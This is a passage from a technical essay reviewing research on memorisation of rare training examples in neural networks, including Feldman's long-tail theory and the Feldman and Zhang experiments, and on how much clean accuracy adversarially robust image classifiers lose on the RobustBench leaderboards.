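| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | at least 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | at least 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | at least 3.1 points |

If the first two rows describe a large and a small group of people in one data set, the same limit lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the small group as for the large one. A group with more varied members, as in the third row, also loses about twice as much accuracy as the large group.

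### Wrong labels

The theorem also covers noisy labels, where the error added by each unfitted example is multiplied by a margin κ. The margin is the probability that the observed label is correct, given all the data, minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose a label drawn at random from the ten classes replaces the true one 20% of the time. The observed label then has an 82% chance of being correct, each alternative has a 2% chance, and κ is 0.8. In the Zipf example, the added error per unfitted example falls from 0.47/n to about 0.38/n. Fitting all 8,500 once-seen labels is still best, even though about 1,530 of them are wrong.

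Memorising a wrong label can do harm when its subpopulation has many other examples. If 19 nearly identical photographs are labelled "cat" and a twentieth is labelled "dog", the learner can infer that the twentieth is also a cat, and fitting "dog" can only make its predictions worse. The same applies to a once-seen example if the rest of the data makes another label more probable. The best policy for noisy data is therefore to memorise the believable once-seen labels, which differs from interpolation, where the learner fits every training label.

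Feldman argues that networks fit nearly everything because standard benchmarks contain few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, which has led researchers to training methods that memorise aggressively. This is a plausible conjecture about how researchers tune their methods, but it does not follow from the theorem. If wrong labels do cluster among the rare examples, κ is also lower for the examples whose memorisation the theory is meant to justify.

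### Does fitting one image help with similar images?

So far, a subpopulation has been a single point that recurs. Photographs almost never recur exactly, so a network's answer on a training image has no direct effect on its clean accuracy. One could alter a trained model to misclassify only its training images without measurably changing its error on new ones. Fitting a training image therefore affects clean accuracy only if the prediction carries over to other members of its subpopulation.

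Feldman calls this condition coupling and measures it with a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. For a subpopulation with one training example, he compares the learner's predictions on that example with its predictions on a random member of the subpopulation. The two distributions of predictions may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of labels. The theorem then holds with λ₁τ₁ in place of τ₁. If λ₁ were 0.5, the 7 points in the Zipf example would become about 3.6.

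Coupling is perfect for a nearest-neighbour classifier if each subpopulation forms a cluster well away from the others. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that keep a wide margin between the classes, if members of a subpopulation point in similar directions and different subpopulations are almost perpendicular. For randomly placed round clusters, about n² dimensions are enough, where n is the number of examples. That would be 2.5 billion dimensions for 50,000 examples, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. However, this condition may be much stricter than necessary.

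No one has proved that coupling occurs in deep networks. Feldman argues that it is likely because their last internal layer behaves partly like a nearest-neighbour rule and partly like a linear classifier. In benign over-fitting, however, a fitted label affects only a tiny region around its example, so a network that fitted a rare bird this way would gain nothing from it. Both accounts may hold for different examples in the same network. In a crowded region, correctly labelled neighbours could confine the effect of a wrong label, but an isolated rare example has no such neighbours. Researchers can test for coupling by deleting a training example and checking whether accuracy falls on similar test images, as Feldman and Zhang did in 2020.

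### A comparison with benign over-fitting

In *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2023), Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues point out that proofs of benign over-fitting for classifiers usually assume one subpopulation per class and random label noise, a setting in which memorising has no advantage. They also note that Feldman's theorem gives only a lower bound on the error and does not show when a learner will succeed.

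Their own model adds a rare subpopulation. The positive class is a round Gaussian cluster centred at a point μ. A share p of the negative class lies around −μ and the rest around 3μ, on the far side of the positive class. A linear classifier cannot put both negative clusters on the same side of its boundary without misclassifying the positive class. Its error therefore stays at about (1 − p)/2, or 5% when p is 0.9, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster can bring its error close to zero.

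This result is limited evidence about memorisation. In the main simulations, with 7,000 training examples and p at 0.9, the rare cluster supplies about 350 examples. The linear classifier fails because its boundary is too simple, and the better classifier succeeds by learning a pattern that hundreds of examples share. Bolatov and colleagues themselves describe the better classifier as only as complex as the data requires.

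They also tested the idea on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. They trained either the whole network or only a linear classifier on top of it, and removed the training sentences with the highest estimated memorisation scores. The fully trained network was more accurate, and its lead shrank slightly as they removed more sentences. That agrees with the theory, but full training also lets the network learn better features, so the lead does not measure the value of memorisation alone.

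### Memorising the input as well as the label

A label from ten classes contains at most 3.3 bits of information, yet models sometimes retain far more than that about a training example. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked whether accuracy can require this too. They measured memorisation as the information that a model holds about its training set beyond what someone would know who already knew the data distribution:

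I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

In some constructed tasks with n training examples of d bits each, every near-optimal learner must retain a number of bits about the training set proportional to nd. This is a constant fraction of all the information in the training set, and most of it is irrelevant to the task.

In one of these tasks, each class fixes the values of a few bits, say 400 out of 10,000, and the rest are random. After a single example the learner doesn't know which 400 matter, so its best test for a new input is to count how many bits agree with that example. Another member of the class agrees on about 5,200 bits, whereas an unrelated input agrees on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. This gap of four standard deviations makes the test reliable. If the learner had kept only 1,000 of the bits, the gap would be about 1.3 standard deviations and it would make many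 mistakes. It must store almost the whole example because it can't tell which bits are useful.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so knowing which bits matter in one class doesn't help predict which bits matter in another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images and expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. A network that had learned from common classes which features usually matter could presumably discard much more of a rare example.

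How much a learner must retain also depends on how many examples it has. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied a learner that must tell a cluster from a background distribution after seeing n examples from the cluster. For Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the learner needs about d/n bits of excess information, up to logarithmic factors and as long as n is at most about √d. For the task with fixed bits, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2²ⁿ, so each additional example cuts it to a quarter. In a long-tailed mixture, every cluster adds to the total information needed, and those with the fewest examples add the most. Within these models, a learner needs to memorise because it has too few examples of a group, and collecting more reduces that need.

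### Recombining rare features

In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps only with new inputs from the same subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can also help with combinations that never occurred in training. In their model, each input contains a few features from a long-tailed list, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. Minimum-norm regression learns the weights of the common features from the many examples that contain no rare ones. When an example also contains one rare feature, subtracting the common features' contribution from the output leaves the rare feature's weight. With a thousand rare features learned this way, the model can handle any of the 499,500 possible pairs, as well as larger combinations. This holds even if each rare feature appeared once and no two appeared in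 the same example.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in a small experiment in which neural networks had to predict the sum of three images of handwritten digits. They added ten unfamiliar characters to the training data, each with an assigned value from 0 to 9 and each appearing once, and then tested the networks on inputs that contained two of these characters. Three networks that processed each image separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18 when they fitted the training data almost exactly. Their losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87 when strong weight decay stopped them from memorising. A fourth network mixed the three images from its first layer onwards, and its loss was about 23 with or without weight decay. Memorisation therefore helped only when a network's design allowed it to reuse what it had memorised.

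The test inputs contained the same character images that the networks had seen in training. The experiment therefore shows that a network can use a memorised image in a new combination, but not that it would recognise a different drawing of the same character, which coupling requires. Strong weight decay also restricts a network in other ways, so some of the higher loss may be unrelated to memorisation. Zhou and colleagues add that memorising can harm composition when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to occur with an unrelated one.

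## What do networks memorise in practice, and does it help them?

If Feldman's theorem describes real networks, they should memorise the labels of many training examples and lose accuracy when those examples are left out of the training set. Individual rare training examples should also improve a network's answers on a few similar new inputs. Feldman and Zhang tested these predictions in 2020 on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

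### Estimating memorisation for every example at once

The direct way to measure memorisation scores is to leave out one example, train many networks to average out the randomness of training, and repeat this for every example. Getting a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 runs per example, or five million runs for a training set of 50,000.

Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out many examples at a time:

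1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this with fresh draws. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet.
3. For each training example, find the share of networks that label it correctly, first among those that had it in their training set and then among those that did not. The difference is its memorisation estimate.
4. To estimate the influence of a training example on a test image, compare how often the same two groups of networks label the test image correctly.

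Each CIFAR-100 image was in about 2,800 of the 4,000 training sets and missing from about 1,200, so the standard error of its estimate is at most about 0.02. Thousands of runs are enough because every network contributes to the estimates for all examples.

The estimate differs slightly from the original score because each network was trained on only 70% of the data. Suppose a training image has a near-duplicate in the training set, and a network labels the image correctly only if it trains on at least one of the two. Leaving only the image out of the full training set makes no difference, so its original score is 0. In the random subsets, the near-duplicate is also missing 30% of the time, so the estimate is 0.3. Some examples with moderate estimates may therefore belong to patterns with two or three training examples.

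To speed up the method, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The network that supplied the features was trained on every image, including those missing from a given subset, so most of the memorisation seems to happen in the earlier layers, which already place an odd training image close to the rest of its class.

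### What the networks memorised

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, as did 18,099 images in CIFAR-100, or 36% of its training set. MNIST had few memorised examples, as the theory would suggest for a data set with little variation and thousands of examples per class. In the samples Feldman and Zhang inspected, images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

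They then searched for high-influence pairs. Each pair has a training image with a score of at least 0.25 and a test image of the same class, whose chance of being labelled correctly rises by at least 0.15 when the training image is included in training.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
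| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on a single training image, which is the case the theorem covers. The choice of threshold matters somewhat, since two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks gave lists of pairs that were about 82% the same. Other network designs gave similar lists.

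Removing the memorised images lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points without the 32% of training images that had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, compared with about 2.6 points without a random 32%. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed only the training images in the high-influence pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

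### How large is the benefit?

The ImageNet effect is modest given how many images were removed. Removing about 410,000 training images made the network wrong on roughly 1,700 more of the 50,000 test images, only about 400 more than random removal did. Feldman and Zhang explain that most randomly chosen images are easy and contribute almost nothing, so the errors caused by random removal probably come largely from the memorised images it includes.

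The loss is also smaller than the simplest version of the theory implies. In Feldman's Zipf example, fitting a once-seen label that the learner cannot infer adds 0.47/n to accuracy. At that rate, fitting 32% of the training set would add about 15 points, over four times the measured loss. The comparison is rough, but I would expect a gap because networks can partly infer many of these labels, some of the labels are wrong, and fitting one member of a subpopulation may not carry over fully to the others.

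On CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised images strongly influenced any test image of their class. The other 94% or so may still be useful, because the test set has only 10,000 images and may not contain counterparts for them. Under the Zipf estimate, a once-seen training image has about a 9% chance of a counterpart in a test set of that size, which would give about 1,700 matches. The observed number is lower but of the same order.

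The CIFAR-100 removal result has a selection problem. Feldman and Zhang chose which images to remove by their effect on the test set, then measured the drop in accuracy on the same set. With 10,000 new test images, other training images would have had counterparts, and removing the original thousand would probably have reduced accuracy less. The ImageNet comparison doesn't have this problem, because a training image's memorisation score doesn't depend on the test set.

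### Near-duplicates in the training and test sets

A training image could also help with a test image because the two are nearly the same photograph. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for such pairs in CIFAR. They used a trained network to find the closest training image to each test image, and a person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest. In CIFAR-100, 891 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set, compared with 286 in CIFAR-10. Few were exact copies. Most came from the same shot with different cropping or colours, and some were different but very similar pictures.

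A standard network had an error rate of 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 duplicates, compared with 26.1% on the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. This kind of benefit is weak evidence that memorisation helps with new inputs in real use, where near-copies of training images are rare.

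Duplicates can make up at most about three quarters of the 888 test images in Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs, although the total number of duplicates, 891, is almost the same. Barz and Denzler's network labelled about 97% of the duplicates correctly, while Feldman and Zhang's networks labelled 72% of the 888 images correctly. The three-quarters limit assumes that Feldman and Zhang's networks got every non-duplicate wrong. If they got half of the non-duplicates right, the share of duplicates would be below half. These limits are approximate because the two studies used different networks, though with similar overall accuracy.

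Feldman and Zhang report that pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from one photo session. More than 80% of the pairs they found had an influence below 0.4, and most of these looked alike without coming from the same set of photos. But a duplicate can have a low influence if the network would usually have labelled the test image correctly without it. Duplicates therefore account for a substantial part of the CIFAR-100 benefit, but probably less than half.

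*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) notes that ImageNet also has near-duplicates in its training and test sets. The paper trained a network on a different, much larger collection, then removed near-duplicates from several smaller test sets, and the results barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how many of ImageNet's 1,641 pairs are duplicates.

### Replication in text classification

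Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated part of the test with DistilBERT on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They ranked the training examples by memorisation, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the network five times. This lowered accuracy on all three tasks more than removing the same number of random examples did. For film reviews, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The review test set has 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences.

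The memorised reviews were atypical, and the researchers could measure this without relying on their own impressions because people had already labelled the phrases in each sentence as positive or negative. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, but the share was 36% in the most memorised tenth of these reviews and 15% in the least memorised tenth. Many of the memorised reviews praised one aspect of a film and criticised another.

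Zheng and Jiang estimated memorisation with influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss around the trained network to approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, point out that deep networks violate the assumptions behind this approximation and that its values often correlate poorly with the real effect of removal. Zheng and Jiang did retrain the networks to measure the fall in accuracy, so the fall is real, but a retraining estimate might have selected different sentences to remove. They also did not look for single training sentences that help with single test sentences, so their study is stronger evidence that atypical examples help in general than that unique ones do.

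### Difficulty scores and pruning

Other researchers rank training examples by how hard they are to learn. The consistency score, from *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020), is based on how often networks label an example correctly after training only on other examples, for training sets of various sizes. It agrees closely with the memorisation score, but mostly because of how the two are calculated. Networks fit nearly every training example, so the memorisation estimate is usually close to one minus the share of networks that label the example correctly without having trained on it.

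A more independent comparison uses a measure, described by Li and colleagues, of how consistently a network labels an example correctly over a single training run. Its rank correlation with the consistency score is 0.85, so examples that are hard to predict from the rest of the data also tend to be hard to fit. Forgetting scores count how often a network starts mislabelling an example it had labelled correctly, and other scores use the size of the error or of the gradient. As Usynin and colleagues stress, none of these measures the effect of an example on its own prediction, so each one's agreement with the memorisation score has to be checked.

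Researchers use such scores for pruning, or training on a selected part of the data. Feldman and Zhang cite earlier experiments in which examples that a network never forgot contributed little, so easy examples are often safe to remove. Removing the hardest examples should help only if enough of them have wrong labels. In Feldman's model, more than half must be wrong if each label has one plausible alternative. On the ordinary labels of ImageNet and the three text tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy, so the removed examples must include many useful ones as well as mistakes. A difficulty score alone cannot separate the two, because the labels of a mislabelled cat and a very unusual cat are both hard to predict from other images.

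### Suppressing memorisation during training

Removing an image takes away everything a network could learn from it, including features it shares with other images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the images and discouraged the network from telling them apart. They gave each training image a random label as well as its real one, and trained an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's internal features, which is possible only if those features identify individual images. On ImageNet this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although the rest of the network was trained only on the real labels.

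Becker's group next added a penalty that changed the internal features whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy with two network designs. The researchers suggest that the results differ because of the number of examples. With many images per class, a network that doesn't memorise has to learn what the class really has in common, but with few images it may settle on accidental similarities. Consistent with this, the penalty improved accuracy on ImageNet only when the network trained on a large fraction of the data.

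The CIFAR-100 loss was smaller on Barz and Denzler's duplicate-free test set, so duplicates caused some of it. In a version of ImageNet with classes of deliberately unequal size, a network trained with a strong penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. This result supports Feldman's theory only indirectly, because the penalty was ten times the best strength for the full ImageNet and because a rare class differs from a rare pattern within a common class.

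Becker and colleagues gave 10% of the ImageNet training images a wrong label. As expected, the penalty lowered the network's accuracy on the wrong labels, left its accuracy on the correct ones high and raised test accuracy. Ordinary weight decay brought a similar improvement.

The ImageNet gain seems to conflict with the 3.4 points that Feldman and Zhang lost by removing memorised images. This may be because the two groups measured different things. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between their scores for individual images was only 0.08, even though Becker's scores were highly repeatable. An image with a close twin in the training set can have a low memorisation score, because the network can learn its label from the twin, even while storing details that identify the image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain more generally that many works use "memorisation"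 for any kind of fitting or learning.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The penalty raised test accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, which lowered the average memorisation score in Feldman's sense. At least some of this network's memorisation was therefore unnecessary or harmful. But the penalty acted on the last of twelve layers, and the earlier layers became better at identifying individual images. When the researchers applied it to all twelve layers, memorisation fell throughout the network and test accuracy did not improve. The gain may depend on where a network stores details of individual images as well as on how much it stores.

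### When memorising replaces learning

A network may fit a rare training example and still misclassify others of the same kind. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens when the training data contain a spurious cue, a pattern that goes with the label in training but not in later use. In the paper's example, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network learns the background first because it is easier, and then gets only the few cows on sand and camels on grass wrong. It has to learn what the animals look like to fit these exceptions if nothing else distinguishes them. But if each picture also has irrelevant details of its own, the network can use those details to memorise the exceptions and reach zero training loss without learning about the animals.

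Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier under conditions that include enough irrelevant detail and a background cue much stronger than the animal. The classifier labels every training example correctly but classifies new inputs by background alone. If half of the new cows stand on sand, it is no more accurate than guessing.

Their experiments on photographs show a milder version. On the Waterbirds data set, which combines birds with backgrounds, standard training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but only 72.6% on the worst combination. Birds on the unusual background had higher memorisation estimates. The researchers then trained networks with more weight on examples that other networks had misclassified without having seen them. This lowered the memorisation estimates and raised accuracy on the worst combination to 88.1%, but average accuracy fell to 90.4%. The new weighting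 could have helped the rare group even without reducing memorisation, so we cannot tell from the improvement how much harm memorisation did. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation can be useful, or even essential, when there is no cue like the background.

In Feldman's theory, coupling is weak for these birds, because what the network memorises about one waterbird on land does not carry over to the next. The claim that networks classify tail patterns correctly is therefore established only for some patterns. The best direct evidence is still from 2020, when networks correctly labelled 72% of the affected CIFAR-100 test images if the training set included a similar rare image, close to their overall accuracy of 76%. The affected images make up about 9% of that test set, including duplicates, and about 3% of ImageNet's. The true share could be larger, because the method misses patterns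 with several training examples, where removing one changes little. For rare patterns with no similar training image, or with a misleading cue, a perfect fit to the training set is no evidence that a network will recognise new examples.

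## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost today?

Adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy than standard networks of the same architecture, by an average of about 14 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 8.5 on ImageNet. By comparison, leaving out memorised training images lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points on both datasets. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network already showed lower clean accuracy from adversarial training in 2017. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent, and in 2019 Zhang, Xing and colleagues split robust error into clean error and boundary error.

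Measuring how much robustness lowers clean accuracy requires a robust accuracy figure that holds up under strong attacks and the clean accuracy of a comparable network trained in the standard way, both of which are harder to get than they seem.

### How RobustBench tests a defence

Croce and colleagues describe the four attacks that make up RobustBench's AutoAttack test, in the order they run:

1. A version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.
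2. The same attack with a loss based on the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, relative to the spread of the outputs. A network that multiplies all its outputs by a thousand gives the same answers, but its cross-entropy gradient can become too small to use. The second loss doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs.
3. An attack that looks for the smallest change leading to a chosen wrong class.
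4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

None of the four needs tuning by hand, so a researcher can't make a defence look strong by choosing a bad step size.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier because standard attacks can fail on them even when harmful changes exist. The first kind has zero gradients, which give an attacker no direction to follow. For example, if a network rounds its pixel values before using them, a very small change usually disappears in the rounding. The second kind makes random choices while classifying, which makes the gradient noisy. The third solves an optimisation problem for each input, so computing the gradient takes a lot of computation.

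AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached.

### Robustness that disappeared

Several defences that once seemed to make networks robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy provide little or no robustness. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table lists four from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies between 89.2% and 93.8%, compared with 94.8% for a standard network. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are between 0% and 1.35%. Another defence from 2020 had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but only 7.4% when attackers restarted the same kinds of attack many times.

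This has also happened near the top of the table. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. It raised the AutoAttack score of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.7% to 75.3%. Attackers then computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the new component, and the score fell to 73.1%. The same happened to a second CIFAR-10 network and to the best one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. For all three networks, the score with MeanSparse is now below the score without it, in some cases only slightly, so the apparent gain probably came from obstructing the attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is therefore the unmodified one, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. It labels about a fifth of the images correctly when they are clean but wrongly when an attacker alters them.

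### The size of the gap

RobustBench does not report how accurate each robust model would have been with standard training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) tried to supply this comparison for all 186 robust models on four of RobustBench's leaderboards. He took each model's clean accuracy and separately subtracted several reference accuracies from it. Some references came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. Others came from standard networks with the same architecture as the robust model, or a similar architecture when he found no published figure for the same one.

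| Data and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
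| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

On every leaderboard, the average robust model has lower clean accuracy than every reference. Bunzel found only two robust models that did better, each beating its matched standard network by about 0.4 points.

The two CIFAR-10 rows suggest that defending against a larger budget lowers clean accuracy more. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 3.5 times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. But the rows also contain different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the budget's effect. The larger budget may also be larger than defenders need to plan for. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

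The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is probably too large. Two of the individual gaps behind it imply a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the network Bunzel used as a stand-in for the very large WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. Six of the 38 robust models use WideResNet-70-16, and giving all six a baseline of 80.75% would reduce the average gap to about 15 points. The exact matches avoid this problem and give a gap of 14.0 points, but they include only ten models.

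Even the exact matches are approximate, because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks under the same conditions. For ImageNet he used an older set of standard networks, although a newer set with an improved training recipe was available, so the gap may look too small. Some of the figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables give an average of 87.5%.

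### How the baseline changes the answer

The most robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.7%. This is 5.8 points below the best standard model, 1.7 below Bunzel's stand-in for large WideResNets, and only 1.1 below RobustBench's standard network.

The smallest of these gaps understates the clean accuracy lost to robustness. RobustBench's standard network is a WideResNet-28-10, while its robust one is a much larger WideResNet-94-16 trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. A fair comparison would use a standard network of the same size trained on the same images, but Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for that design. Baselines also vary for a single design. The original WideResNet-28-10 paper reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's copy reaches 94.8%.

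The largest gap instead overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best standard models often learned from many more images before training on the benchmark. The best ImageNet result, 91.0%, belongs to CoCa, a large model that also learned from images with captions. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best figure stayed at 91.0%, so the labels he used to identify them seem to be incomplete. The gap to the median ImageNet entry is 9.5 points, about half the gap to the best one.

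Someone choosing a model to deploy would reasonably compare it with the best one available. To find out what causes the loss of clean accuracy, researchers need networks that differ only in whether their training included attacks, and the exact matches come closest to that.

### Has the cost fallen?

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Mądry's design from 2017 has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy. By late 2020 the top entry of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* had 91.1% and 65.9%, and the best network from 2024 has 93.7% and 73.7%. These results rule out a fixed trade-off in which every gain in robustness must lower clean accuracy. They do not show how much any one change contributed, because later networks were often larger and used more images.

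Average clean accuracy improved less steadily. Robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.1% for those published in 2018, 84.6% in 2020, 93.2% in 2023 and 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet, the robust models' average rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best standard model's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank from 25 to about 14 points.

Synthetic training images may have inflated the gain in robustness. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that large synthetic training sets resemble the test images more closely than the original training set does. The test images with the closest synthetic counterparts benefited most. Training on only the most similar 1% or so of the synthetic images gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. Part of the benefit could come from a version of CIFAR's near-duplicate problem, although a synthetic image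 can share features with a test image without being a copy of it.

The April 2026 copies of the two CIFAR leaderboards had no entries from after 2024, so newer claims have to come from individual papers. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, added random noise to each image and then smoothed the image with an edge-preserving filter. This lowered a small adversarially trained network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 points and raised its AutoAttack score from 58.3% to 67.2%.

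RobustBench would exclude this defence because it is random. When the attack averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise, robust accuracy fell to 62.4%, which removed more than half of the apparent gain. Croce and colleagues warn that averaging may not be enough to break a random defence, so the remaining 4 points are an upper limit on the gain, if the original network's score is accurate.

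### Large image-text models

Pretraining on a huge dataset does not make a model robust. CLIP learned to match images with their captions from over 400 million pairs, and it can classify images by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on the benchmark. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that CLIP has a clean accuracy of 59.7% on ImageNet but a robust accuracy of 1.2%, at a budget of only 1/255.

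Researchers usually try to make CLIP robust through adversarial fine-tuning, which continues its training on attacked images. TeCoA, the earliest such method, raised robust accuracy to 18.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 25 points to 34.9%. FARE, a later method, lowered clean accuracy by 11 points to 48.8% but reached only 14.0% robust accuracy. Both results use a quarter of the perturbation budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

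Robustness may not account for the whole loss. The versions of CLIP in the comparison had been fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with fewer classes. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, point out that changing CLIP's parameters can make it generalise less well even when the new training images are clean. To measure the loss due to robustness alone, researchers would have to fine-tune a second copy on the same images without attacks. Papers on the subject still treat the trade-off as real. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), for example, describes lower clean accuracy as a frequent result of adversarial training.

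Other defences leave CLIP's parameters unchanged and try to undo the attack on each image at test time. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average gain of 52.4 points in robust accuracy, with a loss of 1.1 points in clean accuracy. *ATAC* (2025) reports nearly unchanged clean accuracy and, in some tests, higher accuracy on attacked images than the clean baseline.

True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the attack used for that last result did not find the worst changes to the inputs. Researchers need to test defences of this kind with attacks designed specifically against them before concluding that robustness now barely reduces clean accuracy.

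Published scores for CLIP are also hard to compare with one another. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers were substantially stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers.

### Many classes and few examples

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, the same image size and, on RobustBench, the same maximum-norm budget. But CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10, which leaves 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. Among the exact matches, the gap in clean accuracy is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

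The difference also appears when the design and training method are the same. A 2023 method that adds synthetic images has WideResNet-28-10 entries on both leaderboards. Its clean accuracy is 92.4% on CIFAR-10, 3.6 points below the standard accuracy Bunzel lists for that design, and 72.6% on CIFAR-100, 8.2 points below. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100 even though that network had 50 million synthetic images, compared with 20 million for CIFAR-10.

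The robust CIFAR-10 network makes about 1.9 times as many errors as its standard counterpart, and the robust CIFAR-100 network about 1.4 times as many. The proportional increase is smaller on CIFAR-100, but accuracy falls by more percentage points because the standard network already makes more errors on this harder dataset.

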